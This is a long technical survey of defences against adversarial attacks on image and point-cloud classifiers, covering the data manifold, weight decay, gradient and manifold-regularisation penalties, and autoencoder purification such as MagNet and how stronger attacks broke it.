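# Using prior knowledge about the data manifold to defend against targeted adversarial attacks

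## Adversarial examples, targeted attacks and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by very little, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labeled the photograph correctly now labels it an airplane. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists 2004 attacks on spam filters among the early cases. It dates the modern method to 2013, when two groups independently found such inputs by following a model's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as each part of the input changes.

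Many defences are designed around the attacks the model must withstand, while others use knowledge of the data. Natural images make up a thin, highly structured part of all the images a screen could display, and many adversarial examples seem to lie just outside it. A defender who knows roughly what natural images look like could therefore train the model to ignore departures from them, or undo those departures before the input reaches the model. Neither method requires more labelled data.

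### Definitions and measurement

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies these attacks as "evasion", in which the attacker controls the input to a trained model and aims to cause a wrong output. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9. It concentrates on AI agents but still classifies attacks by learning method, stage in the model's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST describes its terminology as consistent with the research literature, so the 2025 definitions remain a fair guide to current usage.

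An image with D pixel values, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, is a point x in a space of D dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per picture. Write p(c | x) for the probability that the model assigns to class c, and c* for the correct class. In the usual definition, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also adopt, an attack looks for a perturbation δ that meets two conditions:

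argmax p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The first condition is that the model's top class for the altered image is wrong. The second is that the size of the alteration, measured by the norm ‖·‖ₚ, stays within a budget ε. The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The most common L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use. The L2 norm measures ordinary straight-line length. If all 3,072 values change by the full 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74, almost the same as if just three values changed from 0 to 1. So a perturbation within an L2 budget of that size can include a few large changes that would exceed the L-infinity budget.

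The choice of norm matters for defences. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) proved that no single decision boundary is best under every norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a well-known classifier trained against L-infinity perturbations, whose accuracy fell to 35% under an L2 attack. They argue that the classifier had learned exactly what it was trained to learn, whereas others had called this overfitting.

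The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest account of why such small changes work, treating the model as a weighted sum of pixel values. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score drops by about 0.96. A random pattern of increases and decreases of the same size typically moves it by less than 0.02, because the contributions mostly cancel. This fits an observation in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) that if adversarial examples were common, a few samples of random noise would turn one up. Because they are rare, an attacker has to search for them.

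How well that search goes depends on what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. White-box attackers can use gradients directly, and the standard way is projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that most lowers the probability of the correct answer, brings the result back within the perturbation budget, and repeats. An adaptive attack is a white-box attack that also accounts for the defence. For instance, if the defence cleans the image first, the attacker optimises through the cleaning step as well. NIST notes a history of published defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks.

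Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which no successful δ exists within the budget. Nobody can check every point in a 3,072-dimensional ball, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. AutoAttack is the usual set, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it for its scores. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. One standard network in their study classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

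### Targeted and untargeted attacks

A targeted attack is meant to make the model predict a particular wrong class t, while an untargeted attack is meant to cause any error. In practice, the two differ in their objectives. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) define the targeted objective as raising the probability of t, and the untargeted objective as lowering the probability of the class the model currently predicts.

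Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, because an attacked image that the model classifies as t is misclassified. Robustness to untargeted attacks is therefore the stronger property, because if no perturbation within the budget causes any error, none causes the attacker's chosen error. A model that resists a targeted attack may still be vulnerable to untargeted ones. For example, it might easily mistake a dog for a cat but resist every attempt to make it classify the dog as a truck. Malinin and Gales add a practical reason to test against untargeted attacks: the designer of a system does not know which error an attacker wants, and so may count any changed prediction as a success for the attacker. Most papers on image defences report untargeted results.

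This argument, however, concerns which perturbations exist, while a published score depends on which ones a search found. A poor untargeted search can miss an error that a targeted search would have found, so the guarantee applies to measured scores only to the extent that the search was thorough.

### The data manifold

A manifold is a set that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. If photographs of a cup differ only in the angle of the cup and the height of the lamp, two numbers are enough to specify any one of them, even though each may have millions of pixels. Together, the possible photographs form a curved two-dimensional sheet in a space of millions of dimensions. The manifold hypothesis is that real data generally lie on or near a set of far lower dimension than the space around them. This description fits text less well, because text consists of separate symbols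 and there is nothing halfway between two words.

The manifold's intrinsic dimension, k, is the number of independent directions in which a point can move while staying on it. Its codimension is the number of independent directions that lead off it, which is d − k in an input space of d dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that k is around 20 for a single class of CIFAR-10 pictures, which would leave roughly 3,050 directions off the manifold.

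Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use this to restate the problem. Their attacker may start from any point on the manifold and move it by up to ε. To withstand this attacker, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the manifold. The tube spans all d dimensions of the input space even though the manifold has only k, so a model can classify every natural image correctly and still be wrong across much of the tube.

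At any point on the manifold, a perturbation splits into a tangent part along the manifold and a normal part at right angles to it. A small example shows why this split is useful. Let the data lie in the plane x₃ = 0 within three-dimensional space, so that k = 2 and the codimension is 1. Points with x₁ of at least 1 belong to class A, and points with x₁ of −1 or less belong to class B. Suppose a trained classifier has the score x₁ + 10x₃ and predicts A when the score is positive. On the plane, the score equals x₁, so the classifier makes no mistakes on natural data. Now suppose we add the perturbation (−0.05, 0.02, −0.12) to the natural point (1, 2, 0), which has a score of 1.

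| Part of the perturbation | Vector | L2 length | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | (−0.05, 0.02, 0) | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Normal | (0, 0, −0.12) | 0.12 | −1.20 |
| Whole | (−0.05, 0.02, −0.12) | 0.13 | −1.25 |

The score falls to −0.25 and the answer changes to B. Nearly all of the drop comes from the part of the perturbation normal to the plane. An attacker confined to the plane would have to move the point by more than 1 to get the same result, which would put it halfway to the nearest genuine members of class B.

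On a curved manifold, the split holds only locally. A tangent step of length 0.1 from a sphere of radius 1 ends about 0.005 outside the sphere, so only small steps along the tangent stay close to the data.

An adversarial example can fool a model by leaving the data manifold, or it can stay on the manifold and remain a natural input. Malinin and Gales describe on-manifold examples as ordinary mistakes on natural images close to the original. They argue that no model can avoid these entirely, because its error rate on natural data is never zero. Knowing what natural images look like gives little protection against these examples, since they already look natural. How much this knowledge can help therefore depends on how many attacks leave the manifold, which researchers dispute.

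### Why training data say little about normal directions

In the three-dimensional example, the weight of 10 on x₃ was arbitrary. A weight of 0 or −500 would fit the training data equally well, because x₃ is zero in every training example.

Something similar happens in neural networks. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer whose training data lie exactly in a linear subspace. Gradient descent changes the incoming weights of each hidden neuron by adding multiples of the training inputs. Those inputs have no component normal to the subspace, so the normal component of the weights keeps its random initial values. The trained network's response to normal perturbations depends on those values.

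Melamed and colleagues prove that the normal part of the network's gradient has length at least √(k̂ℓ / 2md), with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. Here ℓ is the number of normal directions out of d, and k̂ is the number of hidden neurons, out of m, that are active for a given input. If half the neurons are active and almost every direction is normal, the bound is about 0.5. To a first approximation, a normal step of length 1 in the best direction would then change the output by at least about 0.5. The outputs grow very slowly with d, while the length of a typical input grows as √d, so in high dimensions a step that is short relative to the input should be enough to flip the answer.

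A second theorem proves that adversarial examples exist, which a large gradient alone does not, and that the same small perturbation works on many inputs. The theorem requires normal directions to outnumber hidden neurons by a wide margin. With 3,072 dimensions, this limits the hidden layer to at most eight neurons, far fewer than in any network in use. The argument that real networks are vulnerable in this way therefore depends less on the theorem than on the mechanism and on experiments that, according to Melamed and colleagues, suggest the mechanism extends to deeper networks.

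Anders and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2020, restated in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), that does not assume the manifold is flat. For any smooth manifold with at least one normal direction, there is a function that equals zero everywhere on the manifold and whose gradients in the normal directions can be chosen freely, within mild conditions. The term 10x₃ is one such function. Adding such a function to a classifier can completely change its behaviour just off the manifold while leaving its outputs on all natural inputs the same, so no test on natural data could distinguish the modified classifier from the original.

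Natural data alone do not determine a network's gradients in directions normal to the data manifold, so in principle those gradients could be arbitrary. In trained networks, other factors constrain them, whether or not anyone intended it. *How to track your tangent space* stresses that these factors include the network's limited capacity, the tendencies of the training process and any explicit penalties, and its experiments found the normal gradients highly informative.

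### Three responses

A defender can determine them deliberately by constraining the model off the manifold. In the example, a penalty during training does this by driving the weight on x₃ to zero. Alternatively, the defender can leave the classifier unchanged and move the input back to the manifold before classification, which is called purification. Here that means resetting x₃ to zero. Both methods give the same score, x₁, in this flat example, but they differ on real images. A penalty changes training and adds no computation when the model is used, whereas purification needs a second system that models natural images, and an adaptive attacker can target that system too.

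The third response is to add supervision on natural data, meaning extra training targets for unaltered inputs, which might be more labels or recordings of how an animal's brain responded to the same pictures. In the three-dimensional example this would achieve nothing, since targets for points in the plane do not constrain the weight of x₃. In a deep network the same weights handle many directions at once, so richer targets on natural images could indirectly change the network's behaviour off the manifold, but this has to be tested by experiment.

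Constraining the model and purifying the input both count as unsupervised defences when their robustness comes from a prior, which is an assumption about natural data built in by hand or learned from unlabelled examples. The classifier still needs its ordinary labels, but the defence uses no extra labels and no attack examples.

The second condition excludes adversarial training, the most established defence, which generates perturbed inputs against the model as it learns and trains it on them with the labels of the originals. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs, and it protects best against the kind of perturbation the designer chose in advance. It is also the standard for judging other defences. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which reviews the use of brain data, acknowledges that such data would have to beat adversarial training to matter much for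 safety.

An unsupervised defence may still use extra data. A purifier may have learned from far more images than the classifier did, and a comparison that counts only labels will make it look better than it is. The line between a prior and supervision is also sometimes blurred. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) adapted an earlier method that trained a network to treat two images as similar when recorded neurons had responded to them similarly. It replaced the recordings with similarities computed from the dataset's own pixels and obtained comparable robustness, though well short of the best defences. In this case, at least, the brain recordings had supplied little that the images did not already contain. The original method counts as supervision on natural data and the replacement as an unsupervised prior, yet the two penalties work in the same way.

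## Regularising the classifier so that it ignores directions the data never use

Natural data do not determine how a classifier responds to perturbations normal to the data manifold. On an optimistic view, even a slight preference for weak responses during training should therefore remove the vulnerability without reducing accuracy. The usual way to add such a preference is regularisation, which adds a penalty on some property of the model, such as the size of its weights, to the classification loss that training minimises.

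### The tilted boundary

In *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, Tanay and Griffin (2018) use linear classifiers to argue that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the data manifold, which can happen even in two dimensions. They reject the common explanation that thousands of tiny pixel changes add up to one large change in the score.

Suppose that one class of data lies at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and that a classifier predicts the first class when x₁ + kx₂ is positive. (Here k is a weight, not the dimension of the manifold.) Since x₂ is zero at both points, every value of k gives perfect accuracy. The distance from either point to the boundary, however, is

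1 / √(1 + k²)

When k = 0, the boundary is vertical and lies between the classes, at a distance of 1 from each. When k = 10, it is tilted by 84 degrees and passes within 0.0995 of the data. An attacker can then change the prediction for (1, 0) by moving the point just past (0.99, −0.10), almost entirely in x₂.

Weight decay (L2 regularisation) removes the tilt by multiplying every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. Fitting the data restores the weight on x₁, because the loss rises when that weight shrinks, but it does not restore k. If the first weight stays at 1 and k shrinks by 1% per step, then after 500 steps k is 10 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.066, and the distance to the boundary is 0.998. Predictions on natural data are unchanged, but the attacker now needs a perturbation ten times as large. This depends on the first weight recovering, because the boundary would not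 move if both weights shrank by the same factor.

Tanay and Griffin's explanation for the tilt is overfitting. A linear classifier can often fit a stray training point by tilting its boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary. For two equally large classes with means i and j, they show that the average distance of the training images from the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

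d_adv = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the two means. Weight decay affects θ through the loss. A linear classifier's score is the signed distance to the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. When that length is large, the standard losses penalise almost nothing except misclassified images, so training tilts the boundary to rescue a few of them. When it is small, the losses are nearly linear in the distance, and minimising them amounts to maximising d_adv.

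They tested this on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, by training linear classifiers on every pair of digits at 81 strengths of regularisation. Training error was lowest with weak regularisation, d_adv was greatest with strong regularisation, and test error was lowest in between. Unlike in the two-point example, increasing robustness beyond that point raised test error, because real digits vary a little in the directions towards which the boundary tilts.

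Tanay and Griffin then trained a small convolutional network on all ten digits with weight decay of either 0.0001 or 0.1. The stronger setting reduced the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. They ran a targeted attack on one example of each digit, changing 0 into 1, 1 into 2 and so on, until the network gave the target a probability of 0.95. The network with strong decay required larger perturbations, and these looked more like meaningful changes to the digit. These ten examples illustrate the effect but don't measure robust accuracy. Tanay and Griffin warn that, in their experience, weight decay helps less as models become more non-linear.

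### The same argument for a network with one hidden layer

Melamed and colleagues extended the argument to simple neural networks. For data in a linear subspace, their proof builds an adversarial example out of the random starting values left over in the normal part of each hidden neuron's weights. The network computes

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x)

and predicts one class if N is positive and the other if it is negative. Each of the m output weights uᵢ stays fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m.

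If the output for a natural input is positive, an attacker can add up the normal parts of the weights of all neurons with negative uᵢ, subtract those of all neurons with positive uᵢ, and move the input in the resulting direction. Random vectors in many dimensions are almost at right angles, so this step affects each neuron mainly through the normal part of its own weights. It raises the input to neurons with negative uᵢ and lowers the input to those with positive uᵢ, so the output falls, and a long enough step makes it negative. The step doesn't change the part of the input that lies in the data subspace.

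For a natural input x₀, Melamed and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a perturbation z of this kind flips the answer and has a length of at most

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m / k′) · √(d / ℓ)

Here k′ is the number of active neurons that count against the prediction, and ℓ is the number of normal directions out of d. If k′ is a quarter of m and nearly every direction is normal, the bound is about 45 times the size of the output. A CIFAR-10 input has 3,072 values, so if each has size 1, its length is about 55. The guaranteed perturbation is therefore small relative to the input only if the output is well below 1 or the dimension is much higher than CIFAR-10's. The smallest perturbation that works may be far below the bound.

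The same analysis explains why smaller starting weights and weight decay both help. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the normal part of the network's gradient is at most β√(2k̂ℓ/m) long, where k̂ is the number of active neurons. Reducing β from the standard 1/√d to 1/(d√2) lowers this limit to 1/√d, or about 0.018 in 3,072 dimensions. Weight decay of strength λ, with a learning rate of η, multiplies the standard limit by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ after T steps. This is the shrinking k of the two-point example, and it has the same effect as starting from smaller weights.

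A learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, which are common choices for image classifiers, shrink an unused weight by 0.005% per step. At that rate, the reduction that took 500 steps in the example would take about 100,000, so ordinary training may well stop before the leftover weights are gone.

Melamed and colleagues first trained networks on 7 points along a line in the plane, and on 25 points in a plane within three-dimensional space. Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation both moved the decision boundary away from the data in the normal directions. They then trained three-layer networks on two larger datasets, one of random points on a 28-dimensional sphere within a 784-dimensional space, and the other of MNIST digits reduced to the 32 directions in which they vary most. For 200 points in each dataset, they measured how far projected gradient descent had to move the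 point to change its label. Smaller starting weights in the first layer increased that distance for unrestricted attacks and for attacks confined to normal directions, but made almost no difference to attacks confined to the data subspace, as the theory predicts.

All of these datasets lie exactly in a flat subspace, even the sphere, which is curved but occupies only a few of the 784 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues leave open the general question of which manifolds, data distributions and networks have a small adversarial perturbation at right angles to the tangent space. Flatness matters to the proof because it makes the normal directions the same everywhere. On a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image may be tangent at another, so training on the second image changes weights that affect the first. If the manifold curves through every dimension of the input space, no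 part of the weights has to keep its starting value.

### Directions the data barely use

Real images do not lie exactly in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% is spread over the other 2,856 directions, so the data vary slightly in each of them. Whether a defender should suppress these directions depends on whether they carry information about the class.

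Vector Institute's *Is Your Neural Network at Risk?* describes images in terms of frequencies, meaning coarse or fine patterns, and treats some of them as irrelevant. It argues that training teaches a model to use the information that defines a class but does little to control how it uses the rest. If this is right, the right remedy is to suppress the irrelevant frequencies.

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, argue nearly the opposite. They call high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance directions off-manifold. If the classes overlap in the on-manifold directions, a classifier also needs the off-manifold ones to separate them with a wide margin. They attribute vulnerability to training that stops before the classifier has learned to use the off-manifold directions properly.

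The cause is the step size. Let σ∥ and σ⊥ be the standard deviations of the data in on-manifold and off-manifold directions. The loss curves most steeply in the on-manifold directions, which limits a stable step of gradient descent to about 1/σ∥². With steps that small, progress in the off-manifold directions is slow, and bringing those weights within δ of their best values takes a number of steps proportional to

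(σ∥ / σ⊥)² · log(starting error / δ)

A direction with a tenth of another's standard deviation needs roughly 100 times as many steps. Haldar and colleagues prove this for logistic regression and for two-layer linear networks. It is hard to tell from the loss that training is unfinished. If a fraction ν of the data overlaps in the on-manifold directions, the loss quickly falls to roughly ν log 2 (about 0.007 when 1% overlaps) and then improves slowly.

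This suggests two remedies that involve no penalty. One is to train for much longer, and the other is to use a second-order optimiser, which estimates the curvature in each direction and takes longer steps where the loss is flat. Haldar and colleagues tried both in an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024). They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under projected gradient descent kept rising until the end, and it rose faster with the second-order method. With that method and an L-infinity budget of 0.3, accuracy under attack reached about 80% on MNIST and 40% on FashionMNIST. They cite 3.5% for an ordinary MNIST network under an attack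 of the same size.

On CIFAR-10, they had only enough computing power for an ordinary optimiser, which they ran for 4,000 epochs. The network was about 60% accurate under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with the 47% they cite for adversarial training.

The CIFAR-10 figure needs a much stronger test. The attack started from one point and took steps of 2/255, so at this budget it took only four steps. It could also have stalled even where adversarial examples exist, because after thousands of epochs with almost no loss, a network's probabilities lie so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient the attack follows can round to zero. AutoAttack includes a loss function designed to avoid this problem, but the 2024 experiments did not use AutoAttack. In the 2026 version, Haldar and colleagues still conclude that longer training and second-order methods improve robustness significantly.

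They found no such gains in networks with batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using the statistics of each training batch. Many modern image networks use it, so even if the effect is real, longer training alone would not help those networks.

### Penalising the input gradient

Weight decay limits a network's sensitivity to its input only indirectly. A defender can instead penalise the sensitivity itself by minimising the average over the training data of

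loss(f(x), y) + λ ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖²

Here ∇ₓ f(x) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To a first approximation, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can change the output by at most ε times the length of this gradient.

The penalty treats all directions alike and so requires no knowledge of the manifold. It can still act mainly on normal directions, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain. Because the tangent and normal parts of the gradient are at right angles, the squared length splits into two terms:

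‖∇ₓ f‖² = ‖tangent part‖² + ‖normal part‖²

Reducing the tangent part raises the classification loss because it makes natural images of different classes harder to tell apart, whereas reducing the normal part does not affect that loss. For the earlier classifier x₁ + 10x₃, whose data lie in the plane x₃ = 0, the tangent term is 1 and the normal term is 100. Training can remove the normal term without changing any predictions on natural data. The penalty expresses the prior that the output should vary no more than is needed to fit the labels.

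Srinivas and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with several methods, including gradient penalties and adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to estimate the tangent directions at each image. They then added random noise along those directions or at right angles to them and measured how far the output moved. The networks passed through three regimes as regularisation increased:

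- **Weak robustness.** With little regularisation, normal noise changes the output more than tangent noise does. The network is accurate, and its sensitivity to normal noise starts to fall as regularisation increases.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** Sensitivity to normal noise has fallen below sensitivity to tangent noise, which has hardly changed, and the network remains accurate. The name refers to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible one for a known data distribution.
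- **Excessive robustness.** The network also becomes insensitive to tangent noise, and its accuracy drops sharply.

The middle regime is the best evidence that the optimistic view holds for deep networks, since sensitivity in the normal directions fell first and with little loss of performance. It could also explain a property of robust networks called perceptually aligned gradients. When plotted as an image, the input gradient of a robust classifier often shows the outline of the object, while an ordinary classifier's gradient looks like noise.

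Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, a model is relatively insensitive to perturbations normal to the data manifold exactly when its gradient lies close to the tangent space. Such a gradient points towards other natural images, so it looks like part of one. They measured this resemblance by comparing each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The match was closest in the middle regime.

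They narrow the relevant manifold to what they call the signal manifold, which contains only the variation that bears on the class. An ideal classifier of cats and dogs ignores the background, even though backgrounds vary between natural photographs, so its gradients should lie along the signal manifold. To test this, they added the letter "A" to MNIST images as a distraction. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

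None of this establishes robust accuracy, because the noise was random. A network can be steady under random normal noise and still fail against an attacker who searches for a perturbation that changes its output.

*On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* (Geyer, Bell and colleagues, 2023) used a more explicit prior by aligning the model's gradients with a chosen set of the main directions in which the data vary. Robustness to gradient-based attacks improved. The defender must choose those directions correctly, whereas with a plain gradient penalty the data determine them.

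### Manifold regularisation

An older technique penalises changes in the output along the data manifold. Its ideal form is the integral

∫ ‖∇_M f(x)‖² dμ(x)

over the manifold M, where ∇_M f is the tangent part of the gradient and μ describes how the data are distributed. Because nobody knows M, the standard method approximates it with a graph whose points are the N training inputs:

(1/N²) Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²,  with Lᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / s)

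The weight Lᵢⱼ is large for inputs that lie close together relative to the scale s, so the penalty discourages different outputs for similar inputs.

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, point out two obstacles to using this as a defence. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are so far apart that nearly all the weights are close to zero. And a function can be smooth along the manifold while changing abruptly just beside it. Their solution is to create close neighbours artificially. For each image x they draw a random pattern ρ that changes every pixel value by +ε or −ε, and they penalise

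‖f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ)‖²

This formula uses very little information about the manifold. For small ε, the penalty averaged over all patterns is 4ε² times the squared length of the input gradient, so it amounts to a gradient penalty measured over a finite distance. The prior is that the output should stay constant in a small box around each natural image, whatever the shape of the manifold.

This penalty works poorly on its own because two random corners of the box reveal little about the rest of it. Jin and Rinard therefore add a second penalty for differences between the sets of neurons active at the two corners. When the same neurons are active throughout the box, the network is exactly linear inside it, so the response at a few points is a better guide to the worst case. They tested each penalty on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, using projected gradient descent with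 20 steps and 10 random starts, and an extended version of AutoAttack that includes targeted attacks and one attack that uses no gradients.

| Penalty | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under projected gradient descent | Under extended AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On outputs only | 34.74% | 20.11% | – |
| On active neurons only | 90.24% | 24.87% | – |
| Both | 69.95% | 40.54% | 36.90% |

Accuracy fell by less than four points under the stronger attack, so most of the measured robustness appears to be real. This is the only penalty in this section with a published result against an AutoAttack-strength test. It raises robust accuracy far above the zero of an ordinary network, and does so without attack examples. However, accuracy on unaltered images was well below the 94.78% of the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues studied, whereas on the optimistic view there should be almost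 no loss. One likely reason is that the network responds much more strongly to worst-case perturbations than to random ones. To keep the worst-case response small, the penalty has to make the response to random patterns extremely small, which also reduces the response along useful directions.

Jin and Rinard also trained a smaller network that an exact solver could check. For 21.04% of test images, the solver proved that no perturbation within the budget would make the network misclassify them. The network's accuracy under projected gradient descent was 25.56%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. It classified only 36.66% of unaltered images correctly.

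Because the penalty does not require searching for attacks, training the larger network took 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with the 80 hours the paper cites for standard adversarial training. The robustness also carried over to L2 perturbations. The network still classified 57.53% of images correctly under perturbations of length 0.5, while the paper cites less than 5% for a network trained adversarially against L-infinity perturbations.

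### Point clouds

A recent method applies a related penalty to three-dimensional shapes. A point cloud represents an object as a list of points on its surface, such as a laser scanner might record. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, use clouds of 2,048 points, so each input has 6,144 coordinates. They give the classifier extra features that describe the curvature and local structure around each point. During training they also make a second copy of each cloud, X′, with a slight rotation and some random jitter, and penalise

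D(p, q) / (‖Φ(X) − Φ(X′)‖² + c)

where D measures the difference between the predictions p and q for the two clouds, Φ stands for the extra features, and c is a small constant. The penalty is largest when the prediction changes but the local geometry hardly does.

Alonso and colleagues use "manifold" to mean the surface of a single object, not the set of all natural inputs. They want predictions to be stable under changes that preserve this surface, and they argue that a robust classifier should respond strongly to changes that move off it. Their prior is a specific claim about which changes preserve an object's identity, and it does not cover unused directions in the 6,144-dimensional input space.

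The experiments covered five network designs and eight attacks. Averaged over these, regularisation raised accuracy by 20.02 percentage points on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed shapes, and by 8.83 points on ScanObjectNN, a harder set of scanned objects. In four of the five designs, average accuracy was also higher than with adversarial training. These averages include some mild attacks, such as deleting 100 points from a ModelNet40 shape, which left even the ordinary networks about 88% accurate. Under a 20-step L-infinity attack on the scanned objects, the regularised networks were between 6% and 26% accurate.

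One of the larger gains is hard to interpret. The network PointNet++ had an accuracy on ModelNet40 under the 20-step L-infinity attack of 8.59% with the extra features alone, 11.47% with the penalty alone and 61.79% with both. The features depend on which points are nearest neighbours, which can change abruptly as points move, so gradients computed through the features may mislead an attack. A second attack, which took its gradients from several other models, reduced the same network's accuracy to 47.53%. If the two attacks had the same budget, the first missed many adversarial examples, and a better adaptive attack might find more.

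## Restoring inputs with autoencoders and generative adversarial networks

Unlike penalties, which change how a classifier responds off the data manifold, purification changes the input and leaves the classifier as it is. One purifier could therefore protect any classifier for the same kind of image, with no retraining.

This can fail in two ways. The classifier may make mistakes on the manifold itself, in which case even a perfect projection does not help. Or the projection may return the wrong point on the manifold. Take the earlier example, with natural data in the plane x₃ = 0 and the score x₁ + 10x₃, and suppose a defender learns a projection from natural data alone and ends up with

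P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + 10x₃, x₂, 0)

This function leaves every natural point unchanged and moves every other input onto the plane, so it passes any test on natural data. But it moves the attacked point (0.95, 2.02, −0.12) to (−0.25, 2.02, 0), and the classifier predicts B, as it did without the purifier. Natural data provide as little information about how a learned projection should behave off the manifold as they do about how a classifier should behave there.

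The main defences of this kind date from 2017 to 2021, and stronger attacks have since overturned most of their original results. Research on purification then moved largely to diffusion models. The older defences are still useful to study because they show the two failures separately.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, built a defence from autoencoders. Each natural image serves as its own training target, so the defence needs no class labels, and Meng and Chen used no attack examples either. A trained autoencoder should reproduce natural images well and other images badly, so the reconstruction error ‖x − AE(x)‖ gives a rough measure of an input's distance from the manifold. The defence processes an input x in three steps:

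1. A detector rejects x if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Meng and Chen set the threshold on natural images, allowing each detector to reject at most 0.1% of them on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.
2. On CIFAR-10, further detectors compare the classifier's probabilities for x and for AE(x), and reject x if they differ too much. Reconstruction barely changes a natural image, so the two sets of probabilities should agree.
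3. A "reformer" replaces x with AE(x), and the classifier labels the result.

The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations and the reformer to remove small ones. On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen found that the defense performed worse at intermediate strengths, where the reformer had begun to fail and the detectors did not yet reject enough adversarial inputs.

They first tested the defence on adversarial examples made for the unprotected classifier, counting a rejection as a correct decision. On MNIST, the system was more than 99% accurate under nine of ten attacks and 92.0% accurate under the other. On CIFAR-10, accuracy ranged from 76.3% to 100%. Accuracy on natural images fell slightly, from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10.

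Meng and Chen also reported that the defence fails against a white-box attacker. When they ran the attack through the reformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to almost zero. They proposed to rely instead on secrecy, assuming that the attacker knows how the defender trained the autoencoders but not their weights. The defender trains eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picks one at random for each input. Examples made for one autoencoder left the system more than 90% accurate when it used another, and about 81% accurate when it chose at random. We would expect the second figure if the attack worked only when the system picked the autoencoder it was made for, since seven-eighths of 92.5% is 81%.

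That attack was weak because it optimised against a single autoencoder and stopped as soon as that autoencoder was fooled. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, assumed the same knowledge but trained 32 autoencoders. They then searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the classifier through all 32 reformers, with some margin, and also pass all 32 detectors. To be safe, they made their detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of natural images. The defender used 16 other autoencoders, none of which were used to build the attack.

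This was a targeted attack, with the target chosen at random from the wrong classes for each of 1,000 test images. It succeeded on 99% of the MNIST images and 100% of the CIFAR-10 images. The average L2 length of the perturbation rose from 1.64 without MagNet to 2.25 with it on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. So MagNet made attacks harder, but 0.45 is only about a quarter of 1.74, the L2 length that results from changing every pixel value by 8/255.

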